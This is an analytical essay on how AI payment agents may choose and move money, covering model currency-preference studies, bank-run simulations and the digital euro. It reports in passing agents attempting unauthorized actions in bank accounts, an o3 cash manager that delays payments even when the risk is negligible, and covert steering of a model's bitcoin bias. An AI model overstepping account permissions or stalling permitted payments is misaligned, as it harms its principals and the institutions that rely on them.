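In March 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American group that promotes bitcoin in public policy, published *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, a test of what models choose when nobody restricts them. Researchers gave 36 models 28 scenarios about saving, paying, settling debts and stating prices, with open-ended questions that named no currency. Each model answered every scenario three times at each of three randomness settings, for a total of 9,072 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the 36 models, sorted the answers into categories.

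| Purpose | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | State and bank money | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Stating prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| Paying | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| Settling debts | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| All answers | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% | 9.6% |

In the institute's headline result, about 91 percent of answers favored "digitally-native money" over state money. This figure counts stablecoins as a rival to the dollar, although nearly all are denominated in dollars. If stablecoins are grouped with state money instead, that group leads bitcoin by 58.3 to 36.0 percent for payments and trails it slightly for stating prices, at 45.2 to 47.0 percent. Bitcoin then has a large lead only for saving.

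Bitcoin's overall first place also depends on the mix of questions and models. A quarter of the questions were about saving. In the rest, models chose stablecoins more often than bitcoin, by 42 to 38 percent. A third of the models came from Anthropic, and these chose bitcoin in 68.0 percent of answers on average, compared with 25.9 percent for OpenAI's. Without Anthropic's models, bitcoin's overall share falls to about 38 percent.

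### What the answers can show

The prompt told each model that it was an autonomous economic agent, and the answers were often based on that role. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote, "As an agent without legal personhood, I face significant counterparty risk". That is a sensible reason for a program with no owner to avoid banks, but the Lagos trader's agent has an owner who has a bank account and the right to sue the bank.

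The choices also had no consequences for the models. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's press release, *Study* (2026), calls the answers "revealed preferences", a term economists use for choices that require the chooser to give something up. A model that picked bitcoin did not have to find a seller that accepted it or bear the loss if its price fell. Models chose bitcoin for 36 percent of hypothetical payments, while all units that no state defines made up at most 0.4 percent of actual x402 payments by value.

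Bitcoin's share moved only from 48.1 to 48.7 percent as the randomness setting changed, and the institute treats this stability as evidence that the preference is built into the models. But this only shows that a model gives similar answers to a repeated question, not whether a different question would produce a different answer.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's weakest claim is that smarter models prefer bitcoin more. The institute bases it on four Anthropic models, whose bitcoin share rose from 41.3 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to 91.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. But the share fell to 76.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and it also fell from 88.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest capability score of all 36 models, chose stablecoins in 56.7 percent of its answers and bitcoin in 37.7 percent. OpenAI's highest-scoring model,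 GPT-5.2, chose bitcoin in only 18.3 percent. The institute concedes in its notes on individual models that the Gemini result contradicts the claim, but repeats the claim in its summary.

The institute concludes that policymakers should prepare for more demand for bitcoin payment systems. It has an interest in that conclusion, but that is no reason to reject its data, which it reports in enough detail for others to find these problems. The data support the narrower finding that many models recommend bitcoin for long-term saving when a prompt describes them as independent actors.

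### Asking the question in other ways

Wu's study is the closest thing to a replication. Wu asked nine models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, to rank the same eight assets several times, and changed only the purpose. Bitcoin's average position was 5.0 as "reliable money", 5.4 as a store of value and 3.6 as a medium of exchange. When the prompt cast the model as an autonomous economic agent, bitcoin rose to 1.2 and was in the top three every time. Wu therefore reproduced the institute's result with the institute's framing, but not by simply asking which asset is reliable money.

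Bitcoin's low rank as a store of value is surprising given the institute's figure of 79.1 percent for saving. One likely reason is that the institute asked about preserving wealth over several years. In additional tests by Wu, two Claude models ranked bitcoin near the bottom as money but at the top when the time horizon was long.

Wu's list included bitcoin, dollar cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills, gold, the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a share index fund and housing, but no stablecoins. A program without a bank account would have trouble holding most of the alternatives to bitcoin, so bitcoin's first place under the autonomous-agent prompt does not show that it would rank above a stablecoin such as USDC.

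The models responded mainly to the properties Wu listed for each asset, such as legal-tender status or a fixed supply. An invented asset called "Bitstone" with bitcoin's properties ranked about where bitcoin did. When Wu gave bitcoin the properties of a Treasury bill, its rank improved by up to two places.

Developers could also make a model favor bitcoin more or less without mentioning it to anyone. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, Wu found a pattern of internal activity that responds specifically to bitcoin. Strengthening it raised bitcoin's share of the portfolios the model recommended by 5.2 percentage points, and suppressing it lowered the share by 4.6 points. These effects are modest for one portfolio, but they could add up if millions of users ask the same model.

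*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' other economic choices also changed with the way researchers presented the options. A model can reason well about each option and still have no stable preference among them. A principal who cares which money its agent holds should specify it in the mandate.

### Learning programs that came to share a money

Agents might also arrive at a common money by dealing with each other, even if none began with a favorite. Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, tested this with simple learning programs long before language models existed. Their economy had three goods and three types of agent:

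- Type 1 makes good 2 but wants good 1.
- Type 2 makes good 3 but wants good 2.
- Type 3 makes good 1 but wants good 3.

No two types of program could satisfy each other by direct barter, so some had to accept a good only to trade it away later. Each program could hold one unit of a good. In every period it paid a cost to store that unit and met a random partner. It chose among if-then rules, such as "if I hold good 3 and my partner holds good 1, offer to trade", and followed the one with the best record. A rule's record improved when it led to consumption.

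In most versions, the agents settled on good 1, the cheapest to store, as a medium of exchange. Type 2 agents never consumed it, but they learned to accept it because type 1 agents would give them good 2 for it. The researchers also gave 48 agents a token that nobody could consume and that cost nothing to store, and the other agents learned to accept it too. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds these experiments in modern code.

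When consumption brought a higher reward, economic theory predicted that type 1 agents would also accept good 3, the most expensive to store, because they could trade it away quickly. The programs mostly kept to the good that was cheapest to store, but in a follow-up with a different learning method, 25 of 30 runs reached the predicted result. How agents learn can therefore affect which money they end up with.

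In the other exception, good 1 was almost free to store, and the economy with the useless token failed to settle, probably because good 1 was too close a substitute for the token. Dollar tokens are even closer substitutes for one another, so learning alone may not lead agents to choose a single one.

In *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*, Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025) object that such models treat a medium of exchange as money in general. Many sociologists consider the unit of account more fundamental. The programs had no prices, debts or taxes, so the experiment helps explain how agents might come to accept a common token, but not why they would stop using dollars as their unit of account.

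### Language models that did not invent money

Language models have far more information about money than these programs had, yet they failed to create a currency in a recent barter experiment. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas gave each agent one good and the goal of getting another. Two agents could usually trade, but with eight to twelve agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. The researchers then let agents issue IOUs, which could have become money if others had accepted them as payment, but this did not happen. Every agent reached its goal only when the researchers supplied money and an exchange with bids and offers.

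The 1990 programs had at least a thousand periods to learn from rewards, which may explain the difference. Money alone also doesn't explain the success of the last version, because the exchange was introduced at the same time. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave language models the same goods to trade for money under five sets of market rules. They achieved 88.6 percent of the possible gains when a central market matched all bids and offers at once, but only 56.4 percent when they bargained in pairs. The design of a marketplace for agents may therefore affect the outcome as much as the choice of model does, and whoever designs it will probably choose the currency too.

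### Conventions and committed minorities

Language models are good at copying a convention once it starts to spread. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and asked each to name one of ten letters. Both agents gained a point if their letters matched and lost one if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still agreed on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

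Some letters won more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start, because the bias developed as the agents interacted. Testing which currency one model prefers may therefore fail to predict which currency a population of its copies will use.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always gave a different letter. A large enough minority of these agents could convert the whole group, and smaller minorities could overturn weaker conventions. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. A firm with many agents might try to change a currency convention this way by having them pay with and accept only its own token.

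However, agents can switch letters for free, unlike currencies. Critics also argue that the agents may only be repeating patterns from their training text. The researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) disputes this. If the critics are right, agents choosing a currency would favor the one their training text discusses most.

### A town where agents kept their money

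Seigniorage and bank funding depend on balances, so how long agents hold money matters as well as which money they choose. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a Nepali town with 100 language-model agents, 762 businesses and one currency. The agents worked, shopped and in some cases set prices and wages. Twenty of them received 5,000 rupees each and still held 96.7 percent of it 13 simulated days later. By two measures, they spent 3 to 4 percent of the gift, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall.

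Money from outside also failed to spread through the economy. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages hardly changed and owners repriced only 0.3 percent of menu items, even though they could change a price with a single command. Software that can reprice instantly may still leave prices, and the currency unit they are quoted in, unchanged.

Replacing the agents' model with another changed every measured outcome, including median wealth, which fell by 22.9 percent. A forecast of how many dollar tokens agents will hold could therefore become outdated when their model changes.

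The town's results may overstate hoarding, since its agents had no principal to tell them what to buy and only two weeks to spend their gift. In one run of 26 simulated weeks, wealth did slowly change hands. A company's payment agent could also hoard less if the company funded it only as bills came due.

### Money tied to computing

In the Bitcoin Policy Institute study, 86 answers proposed units of energy or computing, such as kilowatt-hours or GPU-hours (an hour's use of a chip that runs AI models). All 86 came from questions about stating prices, and no model suggested saving or paying in such a unit. A kilowatt-hour is easy to define, but electricity is expensive to store and its price varies by place and time of day. Units based on computing have attracted more detailed proposals.

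Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, propose a token of that name whose value follows the cost of running AI models. They argue that an agent's main expense is computing, so a budget in dollars buys a different amount of work each time computing prices move. Their system collects public prices from many suppliers, takes the median for each model and combines the medians into an index. The value of one coin in dollars is:

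Coin value = today's index ÷ index at launch

A buyer deposits USDC in exchange for coins at their current value and can later redeem them for USDC at their value at that time. For example, a buyer who deposits $100 at launch gets 100 coins. If computing becomes 25 percent more expensive, the coins are worth $125 and still buy the same amount of computing. The vault received only $100, so it needs other reserves or investment income to pay the extra $25. In a test with steadily rising prices and little new income, the vault paid only 61 percent of redemption requests within five periods and then stopped paying.

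If computing instead becomes half as expensive, the coins are worth $50. They still buy the original amount of computing, but $100 left in USDC would buy twice as much. Holding ClawCoin protects agents when computing costs rise, but they don't benefit when costs fall. People who expect computing to get cheaper therefore have little reason to save in ClawCoin.

In simulations, 2.1 percent of jobs that passed through several agents failed with ClawCoin, compared with 9.8 percent with ordinary dollar prices and 6.2 percent when each agent adjusted its dollar prices with a private index. But ClawCoin also came with software that made all of a job's payments at once or none. Programmers could do the same with USDC, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pricing in ClawCoin. It also omits an obvious alternative, in which agents adjust their prices with one public index and pay in USDC.

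ClawCoin would depart only partly from state money. Its unit is computing, but its reserves are dollar tokens, so Circle would still earn the interest on them. Whoever chose the models and suppliers in the index would gain some of a state's power to define the unit. The index also isn't adjusted for quality, so an answer from a better model counts as the same good if it costs the same.

### A one-year contract in GPU-hours

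Suppose the São Paulo seller agrees to supply data for a year, and the trader agrees to pay whatever 1,000 GPU-hours cost at the end of the year. At today's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the contract is worth $2,000. The seller's costs are either $1,800, mostly salaries, or 900 GPU-hours that it buys at the end of the year. The table shows the seller's profit at three hypothetical year-end prices for a GPU-hour, alongside its profit under a contract for a fixed $2,000.

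| GPU-hour at year's end | GPU-hour contract, $1,800 of costs | GPU-hour contract, 900 hours of costs | $2,000 contract, 900 hours of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | −$600 | $120 | $920 |
| $2.00 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $3.00 | $1,200 | $300 | −$700 |

The GPU-hour contract protects a seller whose only cost is computing. If the seller mainly pays salaries, a 40 percent fall in the price of computing turns its profit into a loss. The trader gains from that fall but would owe $3,000 if computing became scarce.

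A seller that expected the price of a GPU-hour to fall to $1.20 could ask for 1,667 GPU-hours to make $2,000. To earn 4 percent on $2,000, a lender would have to collect $2,080, or 1,733 GPU-hours, which is 73 percent interest on the original 1,000 hours. If the price fell only to $1.60, those 1,733 hours would be worth about $2,773, and the borrower would have paid 39 percent interest in dollars.

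Wages would have the opposite problem, because an employee on a fixed salary in GPU-hours would lose 40 percent of her pay in dollars as the price of a GPU-hour fell from $2 to $1.20. The parties would also have to agree on which chip to use as the standard, because an hour on next year's chip may do more work than an hour on this year's.

Computing is therefore a plausible unit of account for short contracts between firms that both earn and spend in it, but a poor one for wages and long debts. Even those firms may not need a new money. They could agree on a dollar price that moves with a published index of computing costs, as some landlords link rents to consumer prices, and pay in USDC.

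## What changes when payments run at machine speed

Payment agents could reduce the balances people hold and make it easier for everyone to leave a form of money at the same time, because they could speed up settlement, decisions and switching. Settlement speed is how quickly a transfer becomes final. Decision speed is how quickly a reason to pay or withdraw leads to an order to do so. Switching speed is how quickly someone can move a balance from one asset to another, such as from a savings fund into USDC.

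### What was already fast before AI agents

Fast settlement gives dollar tokens no special advantage, because state-backed systems also offer it. Central banks have long run systems that settle each large payment between banks immediately, such as Fedwire in the United States. Households in Brazil and India can pay from a bank account in seconds through the state-backed networks Pix and UPI. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, suggests that agents may prefer these networks because they are cheap and easy for software to navigate.

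Many financial decisions were already automated before payment agents existed. Trading algorithms account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). Banks use fixed rules to release small, routine payments, and large companies have for decades had idle balances moved automatically into interest-bearing accounts.

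Agents could bring automatic switching to households and small firms. A person with a banking app can move her savings in less than a minute, but she may not do so for years.

### How little money a fast payer needs

In the 1950s the economists William Baumol and James Tobin worked out how much money it makes sense to hold for spending. Suppose a household spends Y dollars a year at a steady rate and keeps its other wealth in a fund that pays interest i. Whenever its payment money runs out, it converts another W dollars from the fund. Each conversion costs a fixed amount b, which includes any fee and the value of the household's time. The household makes Y/W conversions a year and holds W/2 dollars on average, so its yearly cost is:

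b × Y/W + i × W/2

Larger conversions save on fees but lose more interest. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at W = √(2bY/i). The average balance M is half of W:

M = √(bY/2i)

The table applies this formula to a household that spends $36,000 a year and a fund that pays 4 percent. The middle row uses the network fee that Bitquery measured on the Base blockchain.

| Cost of one conversion | Average balance | Conversions a year | Average time a dollar stays in the balance | Interest forgone a year |
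|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $949 | 19 | 9.6 days | $37.95 |
| 0.12 cents | $23 | 775 | 5.7 hours | $0.93 |
| 0.02 cents | $9.50 | 1,897 | 2.3 hours | $0.38 |

The balance varies with the square root of the conversion cost, so a cost 10,000 times lower reduces the balance only by a factor of 100. An agent could easily make five conversions a day, which few people would do by hand.

### Velocity, seigniorage and cheap deposits

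Velocity is yearly spending divided by the money held to pay for it. In the example it rises from 38 to about 3,800, although the household buys no more than before.

Suppose a million such households pay in USDC. Their spending stays at $36 billion a year, but their combined balance falls from $949 million to $9.5 million. At 4 percent interest, Circle's yearly income from that balance falls from $38 million to $380,000. Because the tokens pay no interest, agents that manage money well have a reason to buy them just before spending them.

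Lower balances would not make USDC worth less, because Circle would redeem the unwanted tokens, but bitcoin has no issuer to redeem it. Faster conversion makes bitcoin easier to spend but gives people less reason to hold it for spending. If the million households paid in bitcoin, their payment balances would support $949 million of its market value at the higher conversion cost and $9.5 million at the lower one.

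Banks could lose more than token issuers would. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warns that agents could move household cash from accounts paying 0.1 percent, the American average, to accounts paying 3 to 5 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*. A household that keeps $10,000 at 0.1 percent instead of 4 percent gives up $390 a year. Under the Baumol-Tobin formula, holding that much for spending would make sense only if each transfer between the accounts cost more than $200. Some of the money is an emergency reserve, but much of it probably stays there because of inertia.

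Mukherjee considers this a greater threat to banks than stablecoins, and cites a McKinsey base case in which agents put $65 billion of banks' net interest income at risk. Banks would lose that much by paying one more percentage point of interest on $6.5 trillion of deposits, and American banks alone hold $19 trillion in deposits.

Agents that move deposits to better-paying accounts would make deposits more expensive for banks, but this would not by itself displace state money. A US household that switches to a better-paying bank still holds dollars. In Nigeria, agents that compared naira accounts would force banks to pass on a rise in the central bank's rate sooner, which would strengthen the central bank's control over interest rates. Money would leave the naira if the agents' mandates also allowed dollar accounts and those accounts offered a better return after the cost of switching.

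### Why balances would fall less than the formula predicts

Real payers keep a buffer because, unlike the household in the formula, they don't know exactly when they will spend. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 agents with irregular spending and found that a shared pool needed 52 to 77 percent less idle money than separate wallets. Pooling helps because agents rarely all need money at the same time. When the agents' needs were closely correlated, a pool without payments among its own members needed only 12 percent less money than separate wallets.

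Many conversion costs also rise with the amount converted. If moving money into a fund and back costs 0.1 percent, the money takes about nine days at 4 percent interest to earn that back. An agent that expects to spend the money sooner should leave it where it is, however quickly it can act.

Conversion can also stop working. Aave, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, pays interest to people who deposit USDC and lends the tokens to others. On 18 April 2026, the day of an attack on another crypto project, KelpDAO, depositors could withdraw $534 million. From 19 to 22 April, less than $25,000 was available to depositors with $1.89 billion in the market. Xiang and colleagues replayed that episode with agents that kept all their money in Aave and withdrew only to pay. Over two weeks, 4.8 percent of their payments by value failed, even without unusual demand for withdrawals.

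A Treasury bill fund avoids this kind of freeze but redeems only on business days. To pay out 99 percent of payment value immediately, the simulated bank needed a 20 percent cash reserve when it invested in such a fund, compared with 5 percent when it invested in Aave in normal times. Agents that pay at weekends would therefore need more money on hand than the formula gives.

### A run is a race to withdraw

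Suppose a bank owes $1 to each of 100 depositors. It has $10 in cash and $90 in loans that borrowers will repay in full, but it could sell the loans today for only $72. Every depositor gets a dollar if they all wait. But if they all demand their money today, the bank can raise only $82, so the first 82 get a dollar and the last 18 get nothing. A depositor should therefore wait if she expects the others to wait, but withdraw before them if she expects a run. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) traces this idea to a 1983 model by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, which explains how a run can destroy a bank whose loans are good.

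A bank that has already lost money gives depositors an even stronger reason to hurry. If its assets cover a share a of its debts and it has paid a share π of its depositors in full, each remaining depositor can recover:

1 − (1 − a)/(1 − π)

After a 5 percent loss, a depositor who waits while half the others withdraw recovers 90 cents on the dollar. If 90 percent withdraw first, she recovers 50 cents.

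The speed of withdrawals matters because a bank needs time to raise money. If depositors withdraw slowly, the bank can borrow or find buyers for its assets, but if they withdraw quickly, it can fail before it arranges either, according to the IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024).

### Silicon Valley Bank and USDC in March 2023

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology startups, announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours (Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025)). That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits and an average of $1.75 billion an hour, though most of it probably left during the working day. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days in 2008, or about $70 million an hour.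 Silicon Valley Bank's customers were trying to withdraw roughly $100 billion more when regulators closed it on 10 March.

People caused this run without payment agents. Rajan and Ruaño cite research that found run-like withdrawals at 22 banks that month, mostly by a few large depositors and at banks with weak balance sheets. They also cite research that found Twitter helped fuel the run on Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's customers already had instant news and online transfers, and many held far more than the insured limit.

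The run then spread to USDC. Late on 10 March, Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank. Holders could sell tokens to each other all weekend, but Circle could not redeem them normally while American banks were closed. On 11 March the price fell to about 87 cents. Even if Circle had lost the entire $3.3 billion, each token would still have had about 92 cents of backing, so some holders sold for less than even that loss would have justified. On the evening of 12 March the American authorities announced that they would protect all Silicon Valley Bank depositors, and USDC was back near a dollar the next day.

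USDC's price fell quickly because trading never stopped, but holders could not bring it back to a dollar by redeeming tokens until the banks reopened. A government guarantee for bank deposits also rescued USDC, a private token. People moved between different issuers' dollars and did not need to abandon the dollar as a unit of account.

### What agents watching the same signals could add

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that agents could compress a deposit run into minutes by detecting a sign of trouble and moving customers' money on their own (now財經's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026)). Large banks have already found agents attempting unauthorized actions in retail accounts. Barr also worried that traders would react alike if they relied on a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)).

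The IMF had given a similar warning in July, when Adrian (2026) argued in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. He was mainly concerned with trading. In November the Bank of England extended the warning to payments, saying that agents responding to similar information could worsen shortages of ready money (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These warnings are informed, but nobody has yet documented a run caused by payment agents.

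Xiang and colleagues simulated how quickly depositors would empty a bank's cash reserve after news of a loss. They assumed a median reaction time of one minute for agents and six hours for people. Agents emptied the reserve within 27 seconds, while people took 2.6 hours. Both times are shorter than the median reaction time because the reserve covers only part of the deposits, so the fastest depositors can empty it. These times come from the simulation's assumptions, not from measurements of real agents, but they illustrate why a bank cannot wait for a meeting before it responds and why rules on limiting withdrawals would have to exist in advance.

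Speed also affects who bears the loss. In another version of the simulation, the bank reduces every payout in proportion to its losses as soon as it records them. Everyone recovers 95 percent if the bank records a 5 percent loss immediately, but if it takes 30 minutes, agents have time to withdraw in full and the human depositors recover only 90.2 percent.

### Whether AI agents behave alike

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor in a simulated fund that could fail if too many investors left. One kind used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward, and the other used language models that reasoned from a written description. Anand and colleagues consider the experiment also relevant to bank runs, currency attacks and stablecoin runs.

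All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone leaving, because of how they learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying pays $1.20 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of $1.08, while redeeming always pays $1. A program that has learned this average might halve its estimate to 54 cents after one failure. It then starts redeeming, so it seldom gets the good results from staying that would correct the estimate.

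The language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. At intermediate strength, where an investor's best choice depends on what the others do, the models disagreed even though they were identical and had the same instructions. When each received slightly different private information about the fund, their beliefs converged and they acted alike. Identical models therefore need not herd, though they can do so even when their information differs.

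How agents are connected may matter as much as how they are designed. Rajan and Ruaño had a language model play depositors who could read each other's posts, in a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023. More connections among a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. This is only indirect evidence about payment agents, because the model was standing in for humans. But agents that read the same news feeds and watch the same public blockchain would be very well connected.

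Many agents may also use the same few models. Three providers supply 44 percent of the third-party AI models that British financial firms use, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). That figure covers every use of AI in those firms, so it does not measure how many payment agents would share a model.

### The BIS test of an AI cash manager

Caution can spread as easily as panic. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked ChatGPT's o3 model to manage a bank's cash in a large-value payment system. A cash manager decides how much money to set aside and which payments to release first. Money set aside costs interest, but a bank with too little must delay payments. The researchers gave the model three written scenarios and ran each ten times in separate sessions.

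| Scenario | Usual decision | Runs with that decision |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments to make. An urgent $10 payment may come next. | Delay both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and owes $1 and $2. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment next. | Send only the $1 payment | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must decide how much money to set aside for three periods, given the costs of borrowing and delay and a 99% chance of each expected receipt. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

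In the first scenario, the model kept delaying both small payments as the chance of an urgent payment fell from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. It still did so in nine of ten runs at 0.25 percent and seven of ten at 0.1 percent. Changing the wording or increasing the amounts to billions of dollars made no difference. The prompt specified no cost for delay, so the model had little reason to risk paying early.

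Aldasoro and Desai conclude that a general-purpose model could automate routine cash management with human oversight, but acknowledge that the second decision was not optimal. Sending $1 leaves $9, too little for the urgent payment if no money arrives. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank can send the $2 payment instead and still have $10.

Aldasoro and Desai tested only one agent at a time, but the consistency of its answers suggests a problem for a system with many agents. Suppose three banks each have $10, and each owes $1 to the next bank in a circle. If all pay, each also receives $1 and still has $10. If all use the same cautious agent, each may hold its cash for an urgent payment that it never has to make, and nobody gets paid. Aldasoro and Desai list synchronized behavior among the risks and recommend research with several agents. Payments could slow down even if every agent decides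 quickly, which would lower the velocity of money instead of raising it.

### How agents could slow a run

Depositors' inertia will not disappear soon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' habits make it hard for an agent such as Meta's Muse to move everyone's deposits out of their banks. Many people may also refuse to let software move their savings.

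Agents with different principals could spread withdrawals over time. One firm may need its money tomorrow and another next year, and their agents could weigh the same news differently. Adrian acknowledges that well-governed AI could make financial decisions more diverse. This depends on principals giving different instructions, which they may not do if most accept a wallet's default settings.

Some agents could also profit by buying when others sell. A buyer who paid 87 cents for USDC on 11 March 2023 would have gained about 15 percent by Monday. Software could quickly have calculated that even a total loss at Silicon Valley Bank left 92 cents of backing, but so could plenty of traders, and the price still fell to 87 cents. To buy, an agent would also have needed a mandate that allowed the risk, money it could use at the weekend and grounds for treating Circle's other assets as sound.

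A limit in the mandate holds even if the agent tries to withdraw everything. If every agent could move at most 10 percent of its principal's deposits a day, a bank would lose no more than 10 percent a day through agents, compared with the quarter that Silicon Valley Bank lost in one day. That would give it time to borrow. But principals usually set limits to prevent theft or mistakes, and a frightened principal can raise the limit or withdraw the money by hand.

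### Whether speed changes which money wins

When one money is clearly better, speed mostly changes how soon people switch to it. If naira inflation reaches 50 percent a month, Nigerians will leave the naira whether it takes them a week or a minute. If the naira then becomes the better money to hold, fast agents can switch back just as quickly.

A currency that would survive a slow withdrawal can fall sharply if savers withdraw the same amount quickly. Suppose Nigeria's central bank has $10 billion to sell and exporters bring in $1 billion a week. If savers buy $15 billion over ten weeks, exporters supply $10 billion and the central bank only $5 billion. If savers' agents try to buy the same amount in one afternoon, the central bank runs out of dollars and the naira falls sharply. Firms with dollar debts may then fail, which makes the fear that led savers to buy dollars look justified.

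Higher interest rates are a weak defense over such a short time. A naira account that pays 20 percent a year earns about 0.05 percent a day, which is too little to stop an agent from selling if it expects the naira to fall 2 percent tomorrow. If the panic also pushes people past the tipping point in Uribe's model before the government can respond, they may keep using dollars after the panic ends. Speed would then help determine which currency people end up using, because either could have lasted.

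AI agents could move most of Lagos's savings into dollars in an afternoon, but the city's rents, wages and loans would still be in naira the next morning.

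## What central banks and regulators can do

Nigeria could respond to the Lagos trader's dollar payments by making naira as easy for software to use as USDC. It could also regulate the companies that issue and exchange dollar tokens, set rules for payment agents, or restrict what the trader may hold and convert. Governments are already trying versions of all of these, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

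### The digital euro

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is central bank money in digital form. The digital euro would be a retail CBDC, which means the general public could hold it. Banks and payment companies would provide the wallets, but the money in them would be a claim on the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro area). A seller who accepted digital euros would not have to judge any private issuer's reserves.

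Nagel presents the digital euro as a response to the decline of cash, the only central bank money that households can use today. Cash fell from almost half of the value of payments at shop counters in the euro area in 2019 to two fifths in 2024. The share of outlets that refuse cash tripled between 2021 and 2024, to 12 percent.

The European Union has not yet passed the law that would establish the digital euro. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position in December 2025, and the European Parliament followed on 9 July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Europe’s digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026). Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole* (2026), citing the Italian news agency ANSA, reports that negotiators talked for more than 14 hours and stopped on the morning of 19 November without a deal. They agreed to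 meet again.

The negotiators were held up because they could not agree whether people under foreign sanctions that the EU does not recognize should have access to digital euro services. This is itself a question of monetary sovereignty. The United States, for example, has imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. If European payment companies had to deny those judges service, a foreign government would still partly decide who could use Europe's public money.

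The ECB aims to be ready to issue the digital euro in 2029 if lawmakers adopt the regulation by the end of 2026. A pilot will start in the second half of 2027 with 36 payment providers and staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). The pilot version will not be legal tender.

The Council and the Parliament want to cap how much each person may hold, so that depositors do not move all their money from banks into digital euros, but they disagree about who should set the cap. *Parliament heads for pivotal decision on ECB digital euro plan* mentions a figure of around €3,000. If 300 million people each held that much, banks would lose up to €900 billion of deposits, though most people would hold far less. The digital euro would also pay no interest.

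The cap would not prevent larger payments. If a woman's wallet contains €3,000 and her agent books a holiday for €4,500, the remaining €1,500 would come automatically from her bank account. Nagel also expects the currency to support conditional payments, such as an insurance payout that starts as soon as the insurer confirms a claim. Both features could be useful to a household's agent.

The digital euro would be much less useful to a firm's agent. Freshfields reports that the Parliament wants an almost complete ban on holdings by companies, while the Council would leave the matter to the ECB and hints at a limit of zero. An earlier committee draft would have let companies keep digital euros for no more than 24 hours, according to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*. A Frankfurt firm's agent could not keep even €20 in digital euros to pay for data,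 so it would have to fund each purchase from a bank account.

Fees could be a second obstacle. Both institutions would at first tie the cap on merchant fees to the cost of comparable private payments, such as cards. If the fee included a fixed charge of even five cents, nobody could profitably sell a one-cent query. As now planned, the digital euro would compete more with cards for household purchases than with USDC for purchases between machines.

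The ECB estimates that the project would also cost around €6 billion, while the consultancy PwC puts the cost in the tens of billions, according to the article that mentions the €3,000 cap. The Eurosystem would earn some of this back as seigniorage. If 100 million people held €300 each in digital euros and the matching assets earned 2 percent, it would earn €600 million a year, although it already earns part of that on the cash that digital euros would replace.

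People may also not use a CBDC. Nigeria launched one, the eNaira, in October 2021, and IMF research a year later found that 98.5 percent of its wallets were idle in an average week. A CBDC can make a currency more convenient, but it cannot make a weak currency hold its value. An eNaira loses value as fast as a paper naira, so it gives savers no reason to switch from dollars.

### Why the United States rejected a retail digital dollar

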